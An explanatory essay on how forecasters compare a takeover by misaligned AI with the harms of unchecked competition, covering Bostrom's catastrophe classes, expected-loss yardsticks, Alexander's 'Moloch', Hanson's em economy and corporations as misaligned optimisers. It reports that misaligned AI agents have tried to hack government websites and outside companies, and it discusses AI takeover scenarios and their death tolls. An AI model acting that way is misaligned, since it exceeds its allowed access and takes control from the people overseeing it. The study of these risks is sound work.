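# How forecasters compare misaligned AI with the harms of unchecked competition

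## What is being compared, and how severity is measured

It is an open question among researchers who study AI risk whether a misaligned AI would be worse than the harms of unchecked competition. Some expect the worst future to come from an advanced system that pursues goals nobody wanted. Others worry more about firms, states or AI systems competing until they have given up most of what people value, or about a human dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. None of these futures has happened, so researchers have no records to compare and argue instead from definitions, mechanisms and guessed probabilities. Much of their disagreement is about what "worse" means.

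Three questions are easy to confuse: how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, and whether it causes another outcome. A person can consistently believe that a reckless race between AI companies is almost certain, that it would do only moderate harm by itself, and that it is the most likely reason someone would build a misaligned AI. If a survey asked this person to rank "racing" against "misalignment", the answer would depend on which question they had in mind.

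### Misalignment, takeover and competition

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, has a wider definition that includes conflict with the intentions of particular communities or society as a whole. Misalignment comes in degrees and already occurs. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper about letting AI agents run AI research, misaligned agents have tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

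An AI takeover is a much larger event, in which AI systems gain control over the future against the wishes of humans, whether or not humans survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for the severe cases it calls loss of control. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity. Besides this active loss of control, there is a passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system seizing it. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect the danger in time.

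Unchecked competition is rivalry between firms, states or AI systems that no law, agreement or authority effectively limits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats the "AI race" and "rogue AIs" as separate sources of risk. In a race, competitive pressure drives people to deploy unsafe AI even though this serves nobody's interest. With a rogue AI, the danger comes from the system itself, which is more intelligent than the people trying to control it. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by the research group AI Impacts, divides the risks similarly and adds that competition selects for any behaviour that survives well, including behaviour that every party dislikes. Competition becomes a "multipolar trap" when each competitor gains by giving up something they all value, and all of them end up worse off.

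Misaligned AI and unchecked competition are causes, and either could lead to several outcomes, such as extinction, poverty or permanent tyranny. Forecasters therefore have to state which outcome they assume for each cause before they can compare severity. Competition could also produce misaligned AI, since companies under pressure may have to choose between releasing a product sooner and spending more on reducing its risks.

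### Existential catastrophe and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such catastrophes into four classes. The classes depend on "technological maturity", his term for a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

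- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be an example.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because a stable world regime blocks further technological change.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had and that nobody can put right. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience, so that there is great wealth and arguably no one to enjoy it.
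- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and loses them later, perhaps in an encounter with hostile aliens.

These classes describe outcomes without specifying their causes. A takeover by misaligned AI could belong under extinction or flawed realisation. Bostrom also puts harmful competition among machine intelligences under flawed realisation, as one way a mature civilisation could decay after a good start. People who fear misalignment and people who fear competition may therefore fear the same outcome and disagree only about its cause. Bostrom also allows that an existential catastrophe could be good if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened.

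He uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the replacement of people by machines would not automatically count as extinction. A reader who has only biological humans in mind will classify many AI futures differently. He also points out that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, whereas flawed realisation requires a value judgement. Forecasters who agree on whether anyone is still alive might never agree on whether a rich and peaceful world had wasted its chances.

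Lock-in is a state of the world, good or bad, that has become practically impossible to change. The word has a milder sense in studies of technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies it to choices that become difficult to reverse once established, often because of sunk costs or organisational routine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the stronger sense when it describes a country or coalition that grows more powerful than the rest of the world combined. That power becomes a world government in practice, has no rival states left, and uses AI to keep its constitution in force for an extremely long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks the reader to imagine AI systems trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have recognised. If those systems had transformed the world, their values might have stayed in place.

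Permanence distinguishes an existential catastrophe from even a century of severe harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly reserves "strict" loss of control for harm from which no later action could enable society to recover. But nobody can observe permanence. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) notes that a person living just after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover could not know that it would last. She tentatively prefers a definition based on expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Under this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if, judging from the evidence, it does enough damage to humanity's prospects.

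### The futures that recur in the debate

| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | AI systems kill every human, on purpose or as a side effect. |
| Takeover with survivors | AI systems seize control, and some or all people live on without power. |
| Gradual loss of human influence | AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until they no longer steer events. |
| Subsistence economy | Competition pushes incomes down to the bare cost of staying alive. |
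| Human dictatorship | One person or a small group uses AI to rule, and nobody can remove them. |
| Mediocre but lasting future | Civilisation survives and settles permanently for far less than it could have had. |
| Mass suffering | Vast numbers of beings, human or artificial, live lives full of suffering. |

The rows can overlap. A dictatorship might keep most people at subsistence level, and a gradual loss of influence might end in extinction.

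### Probability, severity and expected loss

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened. Expected loss is the outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Bostrom splits the badness of an outcome into its scope, which is the size of the population at risk (including future generations), and the harm to each member of that population. An outcome can be terrible for each victim but small in scope, or the reverse.

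The probabilities are the less reliable part of the calculation. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that in one study a worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)", 250 times higher than a sceptical group did. Lohn thinks such estimates fail to separate randomness from ignorance, and gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, one in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star. But the three unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

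Most of what determines AI risk is unknown. An expert who answers 25% may have strong evidence that the chance is one in four, or may have almost no evidence, with three times as much of it against catastrophe as for it. Lohn would have experts report how certain they are that the catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they don't know. That is more honest than giving a single number. Calculating expected loss still requires a single probability, but reporting all three makes it clear how unreliable some of the resulting estimates are.

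### Three yardsticks

The simplest measures of severity are the number of deaths and the amount of money lost. Both are easy to state and can be checked afterwards. Money can't measure extinction, because nobody would be left to put a price on anything. A death count could also miss permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes from extinction and irreversible collapse. Under permanent disempowerment, humanity loses all meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it, but this could happen without any deaths, and people could even remain prosperous throughout.

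Even the death toll of an AI takeover is uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guessed that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, human extinction would be about 25% likely. In the other 75% of cases he expected roughly 35% of people to die, for an average of about half of everyone now alive. He doubts that extinction is certain mainly because keeping humans alive would take very little of such systems' long-run resources, probably less than a billionth, so a slight motive to spare them might be enough. He also gives reasons why it might not be, such as the possibility that killing most people would make the takeover go more smoothly. He calls these low-effort notes on a speculative topic. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because humans would fight back.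 If he is right, the average of about half describes neither outcome well.

A second measure is the welfare of the people alive when the outcome occurs. It includes poverty, fear, grief and oppression, so a dictatorship that kills few people but makes billions miserable can rank as a great harm. It leaves out people who would have been born later, which some philosophers think is correct. On a "person-affecting" view, roughly, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad such a view makes extinction. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises the same difficulty about counting lost generations as a harm, since it is unclear who would be harmed.

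The remaining measure of severity is the share of the long-run future that an outcome destroys. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only total extinction ends human history. Bostrom calculates that if the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) lives of normal length are still to come. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

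That result depends on Bostrom's assumptions that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and that values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Greaves observes that someone who gives strong priority to reducing suffering is less likely to count extinction as a loss at all. The same person might still dread a permanent totalitarian regime.

It is also unclear what the "share" is a share of. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), discusses measuring humanity's potential by the best future still open to it, or by the future it could expect if it followed the best possible policy. A mediocre world that could in theory still become splendid, but almost certainly won't, has lost little by the best-future measure but perhaps a great deal by plain expected value. Some writers multiply the chance of survival by the value of the survivors'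 future.

### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, outcome A has a 1% chance and would kill all 8 billion people. Outcome B has a 90% chance and would kill 100 million, after which the world would recover fully.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1% × 8 billion = 80 million | 90% × 100 million = 90 million | B |
| Expected share of the long-run future lost | 1% × everything = 1% | 90% × almost nothing = about 0 | A |
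| Expected deaths within five years, if A can happen only later | 0 | 90 million | B |

B is slightly worse than A in expected deaths, but A is far worse when the long-run future is counted. If the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives, which is Bostrom's figure, A's 1% comes to an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, about a million times B's toll.

Counting the welfare of survivors has the opposite effect. Suppose B also reduces the remaining lifetime well-being of each of its 7.9 billion survivors by 1%. At B's 90% probability, this adds the equivalent of 71 million lost lives to its expected harm, making B about twice as bad as A.

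The comparison depends heavily on the words "recovers fully". Even a small chance that B leaves permanent damage as bad as extinction would count towards the long-run loss. The break-even point is about 1.1%, since 90% of 1.1% is roughly the 1% at stake in A. Above that, B is worse by every yardstick. Two people who agree on all the other figures could rank A and B in opposite order because one thinks civilisation is slightly more fragile than the other does.

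The time limit also matters. Suppose A depends on a technology nobody will have for ten years, while B, if it comes, will come within five. A forecaster asked only about the next five years must give A a probability of zero, so B is worse in expected deaths and A's long-run loss isn't counted at all. If instead a tenth of A's 1% probability fell within those five years, A's expected deaths would be 8 million against B's 90 million, but A would still be worse for the long-run future.

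Questions with fixed dates can also miss slow harms. A regime could entrench itself in year four and do most of its harm over the following centuries. A question about deaths by year five would capture almost none of that harm, even though the last chance to prevent it had already passed.

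## Unlimited competition: the forecasts of Scott Alexander and Robin Hanson

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that competition, given enough time and good enough technology, would destroy everything people value. The economist Robin Hanson has forecast one highly competitive future in detail, an economy of copied human minds that earn barely enough to keep running, and he thinks it would be acceptable. They agree on much of the mechanism but disagree about how far competition would go and how bad the result would be, and therefore about whether to risk building an all-powerful AI to prevent that result.

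### The multipolar trap

In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom parents sacrificed their children. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for multipolar traps, in which competitors give up something they all value. Those who give it up first prosper, and the rest copy them or fail. Once everyone has given it up, no one is ahead, and they have all lost something they valued.

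One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, whose pollution problem José Luis Ricón later tried to solve in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers the profit of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter stops one farm's pollution and costs its owner $300 a month. The table shows one farm's monthly profit.

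| | The other 999 farms use filters | The other 999 farms pollute |
|---|---|---|
| This farm uses a filter | $700 | −$299 |
| This farm pollutes | $999 | $0 |

A farm earns $299 more by polluting, whatever the other farms do, because the filter costs $300 and saves its owner only $1. The remaining $999 of benefit goes to the neighbours. A self-interested owner therefore never installs one, although every farm would be $700 better off if they all did. The same problem with two players instead of a thousand is the prisoner's dilemma.

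The fish farmers lose only money, but in another of Alexander's examples, groups that don't compete die out. A few rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until food runs short. From then on, any group that gives up art to look for food loses fewer of its young, and after some generations no artists are left. A group that limited its own births to relieve the shortage would disappear in the same way. Alexander thinks factory owners who would like to pay better wages, and countries that would rather not buy weapons, are in a similar position.

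Alexander separates these from milder cases, in which something keeps the competition from becoming ruthless. Universities, scientific journals and legislatures waste a great deal because nobody inside them gains by reforming alone, but they still work fairly well. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, El and Zou borrowed the name "Moloch" from Alexander for a paper on competing AI agents.

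### What has held competition back

Alexander thinks traps are common, but he gives four reasons why people still have some art, leisure and kindness. He thinks technology weakens all four.

Spare resources are one restraint on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it eat without a struggle until others arrive and breed. Alexander thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty, which Hanson calls the "dreamtime". People can make time for philosophy and love because rivals who do without them don't yet gain enough of an advantage to displace everyone else. The plenty lasts only until the population catches up with it. Humans would take a long time to reach that point, but software minds could multiply as fast as someone could build computers for them.

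The human body also limits how far competition can go. A slave owner who stopped feeding his slaves would soon get less work out of them, so cruelty stops being profitable at some point. Pregnancy takes nine months, which slows the growth of even a sect that wants as many children as possible. But technology can weaken these limits, since drugs can reduce the need for sleep, tracking devices can make escape harder, and robots don't need food or rest.

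Much of modern competition also involves pleasing people, because companies need customers and workers, and politicians need votes. A coffee plantation can't let its coffee get too bad, or its wages too low, if buyers and pickers can go elsewhere. Alexander considers this arrangement fragile. The owner might find a pesticide that makes customers ill without their knowing the cause, or a machine that picks coffee more cheaply than people do. People who earn nothing would also have little to spend, so companies would lose their reason to please them. In politics, better propaganda could let a party win votes without serving voters.

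The last protection is coordination, by which he means agreements with some way of enforcing them. Governments, schools, guilds, religions and groups of friends all do this. He grants that the internet helps people organise, but technology also gives them ways to trade that no authority can trace or stop. Coordination also works only if those who coordinate hold most of the force. Nobody could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than all of humanity, keep an agreement it chose to ignore.

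This is a good argument that the protections depend on circumstances, but it is much weaker as a forecast because Alexander gives no dates or probabilities and doesn't show that technology will damage coordination faster than it improves it. The four protections also don't have to fail together. If coordination survived, people could use it to preserve some of the others, for example by limiting how many copies of a mind anyone may run.

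### A single power as the remedy

Alexander doesn't think local solutions are enough. A country that banned every harmful form of competition inside its borders would still face foreign armies, companies and diseases. It would have to compete too, spend more and more on defending itself, or be overrun. He suggests that a monarch escapes competition at home, but the country then depends on the whims of one person, who still competes with other rulers.

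Alexander concludes that the process will stop only if a single power controls everything and acts on human values. He calls this power a "gardener" and thinks it would have to be a superintelligence. An AI that could improve its own design might pull so far ahead that no rival could catch up, and could then prevent new rivals from appearing. This requires one system to gain that ability well before the others. If several improved themselves at the same speed, he expects the result to be worse than ordinary competition, because the competitors would be far more capable than any before them.

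The AI in this remedy also has to be aligned, meaning that its goals fit human values. A misaligned superintelligence would have the same total control but use it for something worthless, such as making as many paper clips as possible. Unless people make an extraordinary effort, Alexander expects civilisation either to hand control to such an AI or, without any central control, to keep competing until nothing of value remains.

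Measured by the share of the long-run future destroyed, these two outcomes look equally bad, but one consideration makes competition worse. A single ruling AI could, without being outcompeted, act on the slight motive to spare humans that Greenblatt mentions. Alexander points out that rats racing to fill an island don't set aside a corner for the artists among them, and that competitors under enough pressure would not leave humans even one galaxy. That holds only if a tiny saving decides who wins, or if nothing stops a stronger party from seizing what was set aside. Competition under secure property rights would be less destructive.

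### Why copying drives wages down

The competitive ending in Alexander's essay comes from Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and work as that person would. Hanson expects ems to appear within a century or so.

The forecast rests mainly on what happens to wages when employers can copy workers. In a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes, Hanson builds on Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than total output. Raising a human worker takes about two decades, while adding an em only requires copying a file and buying or renting a computer. As long as an em earns more than its computer costs, running another is profitable. Each extra worker makes the next one slightly less valuable,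 and the copying stops when an hour's work pays no more than an hour's running costs.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 human accountants earn $40 an hour, and an em who does the job equally well costs $2 an hour to run. Suppose also that the value of an extra hour of accounting halves whenever the number of accountants quadruples.

| Accountants at work | Hourly wage | Profit per hour from running one more em |
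|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40 | $38 |
| 4,000 | $20 | $18 |
| 16,000 | $10 | $8 |
| 100,000 | $4 | $2 |
| 400,000 | $2 | $0 |

The process ends with 400,000 accountants at $2 an hour. Together they earn $800,000 an hour, 20 times what the original 1,000 earned, but each earns only the minimum. Better technology wouldn't help them either, because if it cut the running cost to $1, the number of accountants would grow to 1.6 million and the wage would also fall to $1. A human accountant who needed $10 an hour to live would have struggled from the third row onwards.

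Competition among ems can push wages down without any employer deliberately doing so. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, described an em who earns more than her computing costs and is undercut by a similar em, perhaps her own copy, who will work for a cent less. Refusing to compete doesn't help her, since an em who can't pay for her computer stops running. In a Gizmodo interview, Hanson allowed for wages above running costs, with a premium of whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for a type of job. Two are enough because each can supply as many copies as employers want.

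A government could try to stop this with a minimum wage. Hanson agrees that such laws could raise wages, but he thinks they would put the places that passed them at a disadvantage. The further the legal wage rose above the market wage, the more businesspeople would want to evade it, for instance by running hidden copies of themselves, and enforcement might have to be draconian. Governments face the same problem as the fish farmers, because each would prefer higher wages everywhere but loses business if it raises them alone.

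The economist Bryan Caplan, a severe critic, accepts the core of this argument. Writing on Econlib, he calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological humans over several centuries, but thinks it would apply once minds could be copied like software. The argument would apply to any software that could replace human workers, not only copies of brains. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about human wages, based on diminishing returns to labour.

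### Life at the subsistence wage

In Hanson's forecast, ems outnumber humans and crowd into a few dense, hot cities, though they mostly live and work in virtual reality. They work most of the time because they earn so little. According to his summary of *The Age of Em*, most ems run much faster than a human brain, and most are temporary copies deleted after one short task. Employers usually copy whole teams at once. The typical worker has lived 50 or more years of subjective time, because Hanson expects experience to keep productivity high until then.

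Hanson also expects the economy to double about every month, which would make it roughly 4,000 times larger in a year. Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib (2016), replied that this is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson has no extraordinary evidence.

Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins of this society. Hanson told Gizmodo that wages would be far below what a human needs to survive, so humans have to live on property, pensions or someone's generosity. A person who owned a small piece of an economy growing that fast could be rich. It is less clear what would happen to people who owned nothing, or why ems would keep respecting the property of a slow and unproductive minority.

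Hanson notes that supply and demand set the price of an em's labour but don't determine whether ems would be slaves or free. Two em economies with identical wages could therefore differ greatly in how much coercion there was.

Hanson doesn't call this a catastrophe. In a passage quoted on Econlib, he reminds readers that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan thinks such attempts to calm readers consistently backfire. Hanson has a point, though, because a poor life can still be worth living, and poverty might be less painful for an em. An em at subsistence would be able to pay for its computing time and would not necessarily be hungry or ill.

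Because the em population is so large, a small disagreement about how an em feels during a working day could change the assessment of Hanson's future from very good to very bad. Suppose each of the original 1,000 accountants has a life worth 100 units of well-being, and each of the 400,000 ems has a life worth 1 unit. If well-being simply adds up, the ems have four times as much in total. Philosophers call the view that a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living is better than a small one with excellent lives the "Repugnant Conclusion". Ricón, who accepts it "in a way", remarks that a utilitarian like Alexander need not regard crowding as bad. But if each em's life were worth −1, slightly worse than not existing, the ems' total would be −400,000, and the em economy would be a disaster.

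Caplan also objected on Econlib that Hanson predicts em behaviour from what humans typically do, even though Hanson says employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humans. Caplan expects them to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life who serve without complaint. In that case ems might resent their situation less than a typical person would, but their society would contain less of the friendship, ambition and culture that Hanson describes.

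Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016) identifies two doubtful assumptions about timing in Hanson's forecast. The first is that human-level intelligence is so hard to understand that ems will live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds AI from scratch. The second is that ems will remain too opaque for anyone to redesign them drastically for quite a while, with enhancements at most doubling their IQ. AI companies have since built capable general systems without copying a brain, so the order of events Hanson assumed looks less likely than it did in 2016. The second assumption matters more for the severity of the harms, because competition can only choose among recognisably human minds as long as nobody can redesign an em.

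### A rich society with nobody in it

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom had already considered what would happen after that limit disappeared. He rejected the idea that evolution tends towards more worthwhile forms of life. Humans enjoy play, humour, music and idle conversation partly because these once helped their ancestors survive or attract mates. If uploaded minds could prove their abilities with less effort, those that spent all their time on work might outcompete those that still had fun.

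In Bostrom's other scenario, an uploaded person finds it more efficient to buy standard modules for arithmetic, then language, then planning, than to do these things within a single mind. Each purchase is sensible, but eventually there may be only a network of modules trading with one another, very productive and possibly without any conscious experience. He concluded that in some circumstances the only way to avoid this would be coordinated control of evolution across the world, which would require what he calls a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level.

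Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* describes the end state as a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He compares it to "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander quotes the passage as the final sacrifice that competition could force. Such a society is also Bostrom's example of a flawed realisation, although by economic output it would be the most successful civilisation in history.

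Whether competition would remove consciousness depends on whether unconscious systems could do the same work with fewer resources. If every system that plans and learns well enough is conscious, competitors have nothing to gain by getting rid of consciousness. If an unconscious substitute can do the same work, even a small saving in resources is enough for it to displace conscious minds. Suppose that both kinds of mind reinvest everything they earn and that the unconscious kind grows 1% faster each month. If it started as one worker in a thousand, it would outnumber conscious minds by about 21 to 1 after 1,000 months, or 83 years. Nobody knows which assumption is true, so the argument shows how consciousness could be lost but doesn't establish that it would be.

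It also explains why the same process can lead to both the future Hanson forecasts and the one Bostrom fears. Hanson describes a period in which workers are still copies of humans. A reader could accept his whole forecast, find it tolerable, and still dread what comes after.

### Hanson's reply: competition prevents decay

Hanson answered Alexander in *Earth*, a post on Overcoming Bias that he wrote after the philosopher Agnes Callard asked for his opinion of the essay. He reads "Moloch" as a name for competition in general, or at least the bad sort, and objects that Alexander has neither evidence nor theory to show that it will take away everything people value, which it has not done so far. Life has competed for four billion years, and creatures with brains have done so for at least half a billion. Hanson believes that the lives of those creatures, and of the roughly hundred billion humans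 who have ever lived, were on average worth living.

That record is long, but almost all of it comes from conditions that Alexander expects to end. No animal could copy itself in a second or redesign its own mind, so the record is poor evidence about an economy of copyable minds. Alexander has no better evidence, however. The claim about average lives is also disputable, since most wild animals die young and nobody has a reliable measure of their well-being.

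Hanson's second argument is that the remedy, a world government or a ruling AI, would have no rivals to take over if it failed. He argues that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust solution to "rot and suicide", his term for the tendency of large systems to decay or destroy themselves. When an empire or a company fails, rivals replace it. Hanson adds that a central ruler might forbid expansion to distant places because it could not control them, and everything people might have built there would also be lost.

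In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online dialogue, one speaker suggests that organisations without rivals degrade until they are barely competent enough to avoid destroying themselves, and that two simultaneous crises then bring them down. If so, a permanent gardener would be impossible. The speaker thinks a world government might still work, at least for a time, as a coordinating body above many smaller ones.

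It is uncertain how strong the tendency to rot is and whether it would affect machines. Commenting on a later Overcoming Bias post, one reader could not see why Hanson thinks contemporary culture and governance are decaying. Another argued that things people value often end while still working well because someone has stopped paying for them. An AI might also avoid the usual human causes of decay, such as succession and corruption, by storing its goals and checking every copy of itself against them. If it could, the danger would be a permanent dictatorship, which could be just as bad as a failing one.

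Hanson and Alexander disagree most deeply about values. Hanson expects competition to keep changing what people want until their descendants value reproduction directly and abstractly. He thinks their values would not need to change after that. He suspects that Alexander wants today's values to last instead, and asks in how much detail they should be preserved. Few people would insist that their descendants enjoy the same films. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate by text, stop talking aloud, and largely lose interest in music, and this doesn't seem terrible to him.

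Hanson's example, losing music in a world full of other arts, is much milder than losing consciousness, and he says only that he accepts modest "value drift" within the range he considers plausible. He and Alexander therefore disagree partly about how far values would drift, which arguments about the worth of music cannot settle.

He says he might change his mind and take the chance on an AI ruler if he were quite sure that every alternative led to almost no value in the long run. If an aligned ruler would secure all of the future's value and a misaligned one none of it, trying to create an aligned ruler is better than continuing to compete only when the chance of success is higher than the share of value that competition would preserve. Alexander puts that share near zero, in which case a 5% chance of success would justify the attempt. If competition would preserve half of the value, the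 chance of success would have to be above 50%.

Hanson recommends innovation rather than an AI ruler. People would test solutions on a small scale and use the successes to persuade others. This approach suits some of Alexander's examples, such as hospitals that can't read each other's medical records. It suits arms races less well, because a country that disarms as an experiment may not survive. In a note added later, Hanson acknowledges readers who say that Alexander meant only that bad equilibria are bad. He answers that this would not support the plan for an AI ruler. He is right, because the lake example shows only that people can get stuck. The claim that only a superintelligence could free them depends on Alexander's further claims about technology.

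### Ricón's reply: contracts and mild unselfishness

Ricón thinks Alexander's traps depend on an unrealistic picture of people. He suggests that people who were 95% selfish instead of 100% could escape most of the traps. Alexander had imagined a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who objects. Everybody hates the rule, but they all obey it because they fear being killed by the others. Ricón replies that somebody would eventually tell their family that the rule is absurd. Instead of killing them, the family would find that they all agreed and would tell their friends.

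He adds that people rarely face a prisoner's dilemma only once, and repeated dealings reward cooperation. In an experiment he cites, even actual prisoners often cooperated, though the simple theory predicted that none would. He also points to research that found no general race to the bottom in pollution control, and to countries that live without armies beside stronger neighbours. Unlike rats or cancer cells, people can also foresee a trap and change the rules.

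In the fish-farm example, mild unselfishness would solve the problem only if filters were much cheaper. Ricón doesn't define "95% selfish", but it could mean that an owner values each dollar gained by a neighbour at 5 cents. A filter gives the neighbours $999, which he would value at about $50, and saves him $1. It costs $300, so he still wouldn't buy it. Without an agreement, he would install one only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more.

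Ricón proposes a contract in which all 1,000 owners promise to buy a filter, and the promise binds them only if everyone signs. Each owner signs because they will earn $700 if the contract takes effect and $0 if it doesn't. Afterwards, a court fines anyone who switches off their filter, which removes the temptation to do so and earn $999. In theory, this works even if the owners are completely selfish.

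Requiring every owner to sign also gives each one a veto. Ricón considers a stubborn farmer who demands a payment from each of the others before he will sign. However much they pay him, total profit stays at $700,000 a month, so the lake stays clean and only the split of the profit changes. Ricón would have courts decide whether the farmer ever had a right to pollute.

The owners could drop the requirement that everyone sign, but then each owner could earn more by staying out. If 600 farms use filters, each of them earns $300 and each polluter earns $600. The members are still better off than with no agreement, and they might put up with the free riders if the number of farms on the lake never changed. In the economies that Alexander and Bostrom worry about, the polluters would invest their extra profit in more farms, and their share of the lake would grow every year.

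Alexander already counts contracts and courts among the forms of coordination that protect people, so the solution contradicts him less than it first appears to. Ricón objects to treating every such arrangement as a kind of government. He distinguishes government, which is large and hard to challenge, from "governance", which can consist of many small institutions that each deal with a particular problem. If he is right, people can escape many traps without a single ruler, and Alexander concludes too quickly that the existence of traps creates a need for a superintelligence.

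Ricón separates problems that somebody knows how to solve from those that nobody does, and he puts the two most severe cases, the em economy and a bad superintelligence, in the second group. He suggests in passing that laws could restrain ems as they restrain people now, but he leaves both problems open and says only that people are fairly safe until one of them arrives. States that compete to build such minds have no higher court to enforce a contract between them. A binding agreement to limit the copying of minds would also have to cover nearly every country, because any country outside it could run as many as its computers allowed.

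## Corporations and markets as a comparison for misaligned AI

While Alexander and Hanson wrote about competition between minds that nobody has built yet, two science fiction writers argued in December 2017 that profit-seeking companies already behave like the AI people fear, because they pursue a goal nobody would choose for society as a whole. If they are right, researchers can study the history of companies to learn about misaligned optimisers. Companies have done a great deal of harm but have not caused human extinction, so people have used this history to argue both that markets are the real danger and that a misaligned AI might be survivable.

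### The company as a machine with the wrong goal

Ted Chiang's (2017) *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries, redesigns itself to pick more, and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea. He calls the missing ability "insight" and says companies lack it too. Their managers may have it as individuals, but the market rewards them for treating whatever sells as good. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

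He worries about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which had escaped antitrust action partly because they didn't raise prices for consumers. He thinks technology billionaires are sincere about AI, but that they assume a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they built their own companies that way. He wants companies to reconsider what they are doing, as a person might after a shock, but he doesn't want to abolish capitalism.

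The novelist Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls companies "old, slow AI" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began letting anyone register a company for a fee. A company is legally a person, and it replaces its employees much as a body replaces its cells. Companies have different stated purposes, but each needs revenue to avoid going bankrupt or being bought. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this pattern, in which agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as money or power.

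Stross considers regulators the main defence but describes two ways they fail. An industry can capture its regulator, because few outsiders understand the technology well enough to work for the regulator. Rules can also come too late. In 2011, the European Union required websites to warn visitors about tracking cookies, but sites already had other ways to track people.

Chiang and Stross both compare misaligned AI to corporations but draw different conclusions. Chiang sees the comparison as a reason to discount the fear of AI. Stross doesn't expect human-like AI soon either, but he says that defences against companies would work even worse against software that changes faster than the law can.

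### Alexander's reply to Chiang

Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepts the likeness and explains it with the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that keeps selecting for one result. Evolution selects for offspring, markets for money and elections for votes. Facebook's staff know that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could likewise understand human values and have no reason to serve them. This also answers Chiang's puzzle about insight, since an AI that wanted strawberry fields could reflect indefinitely and still want them.

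Alexander rejects the conclusion that AI fears are foolish. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody would take this as proof that fusion power is impossible. He doesn't count the billionaires' psychology as evidence either. Many Hollywood celebrities warn about global warming, but bad behaviour in Hollywood has no bearing on the climate. He also says Chiang has the history wrong, since Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest in it.

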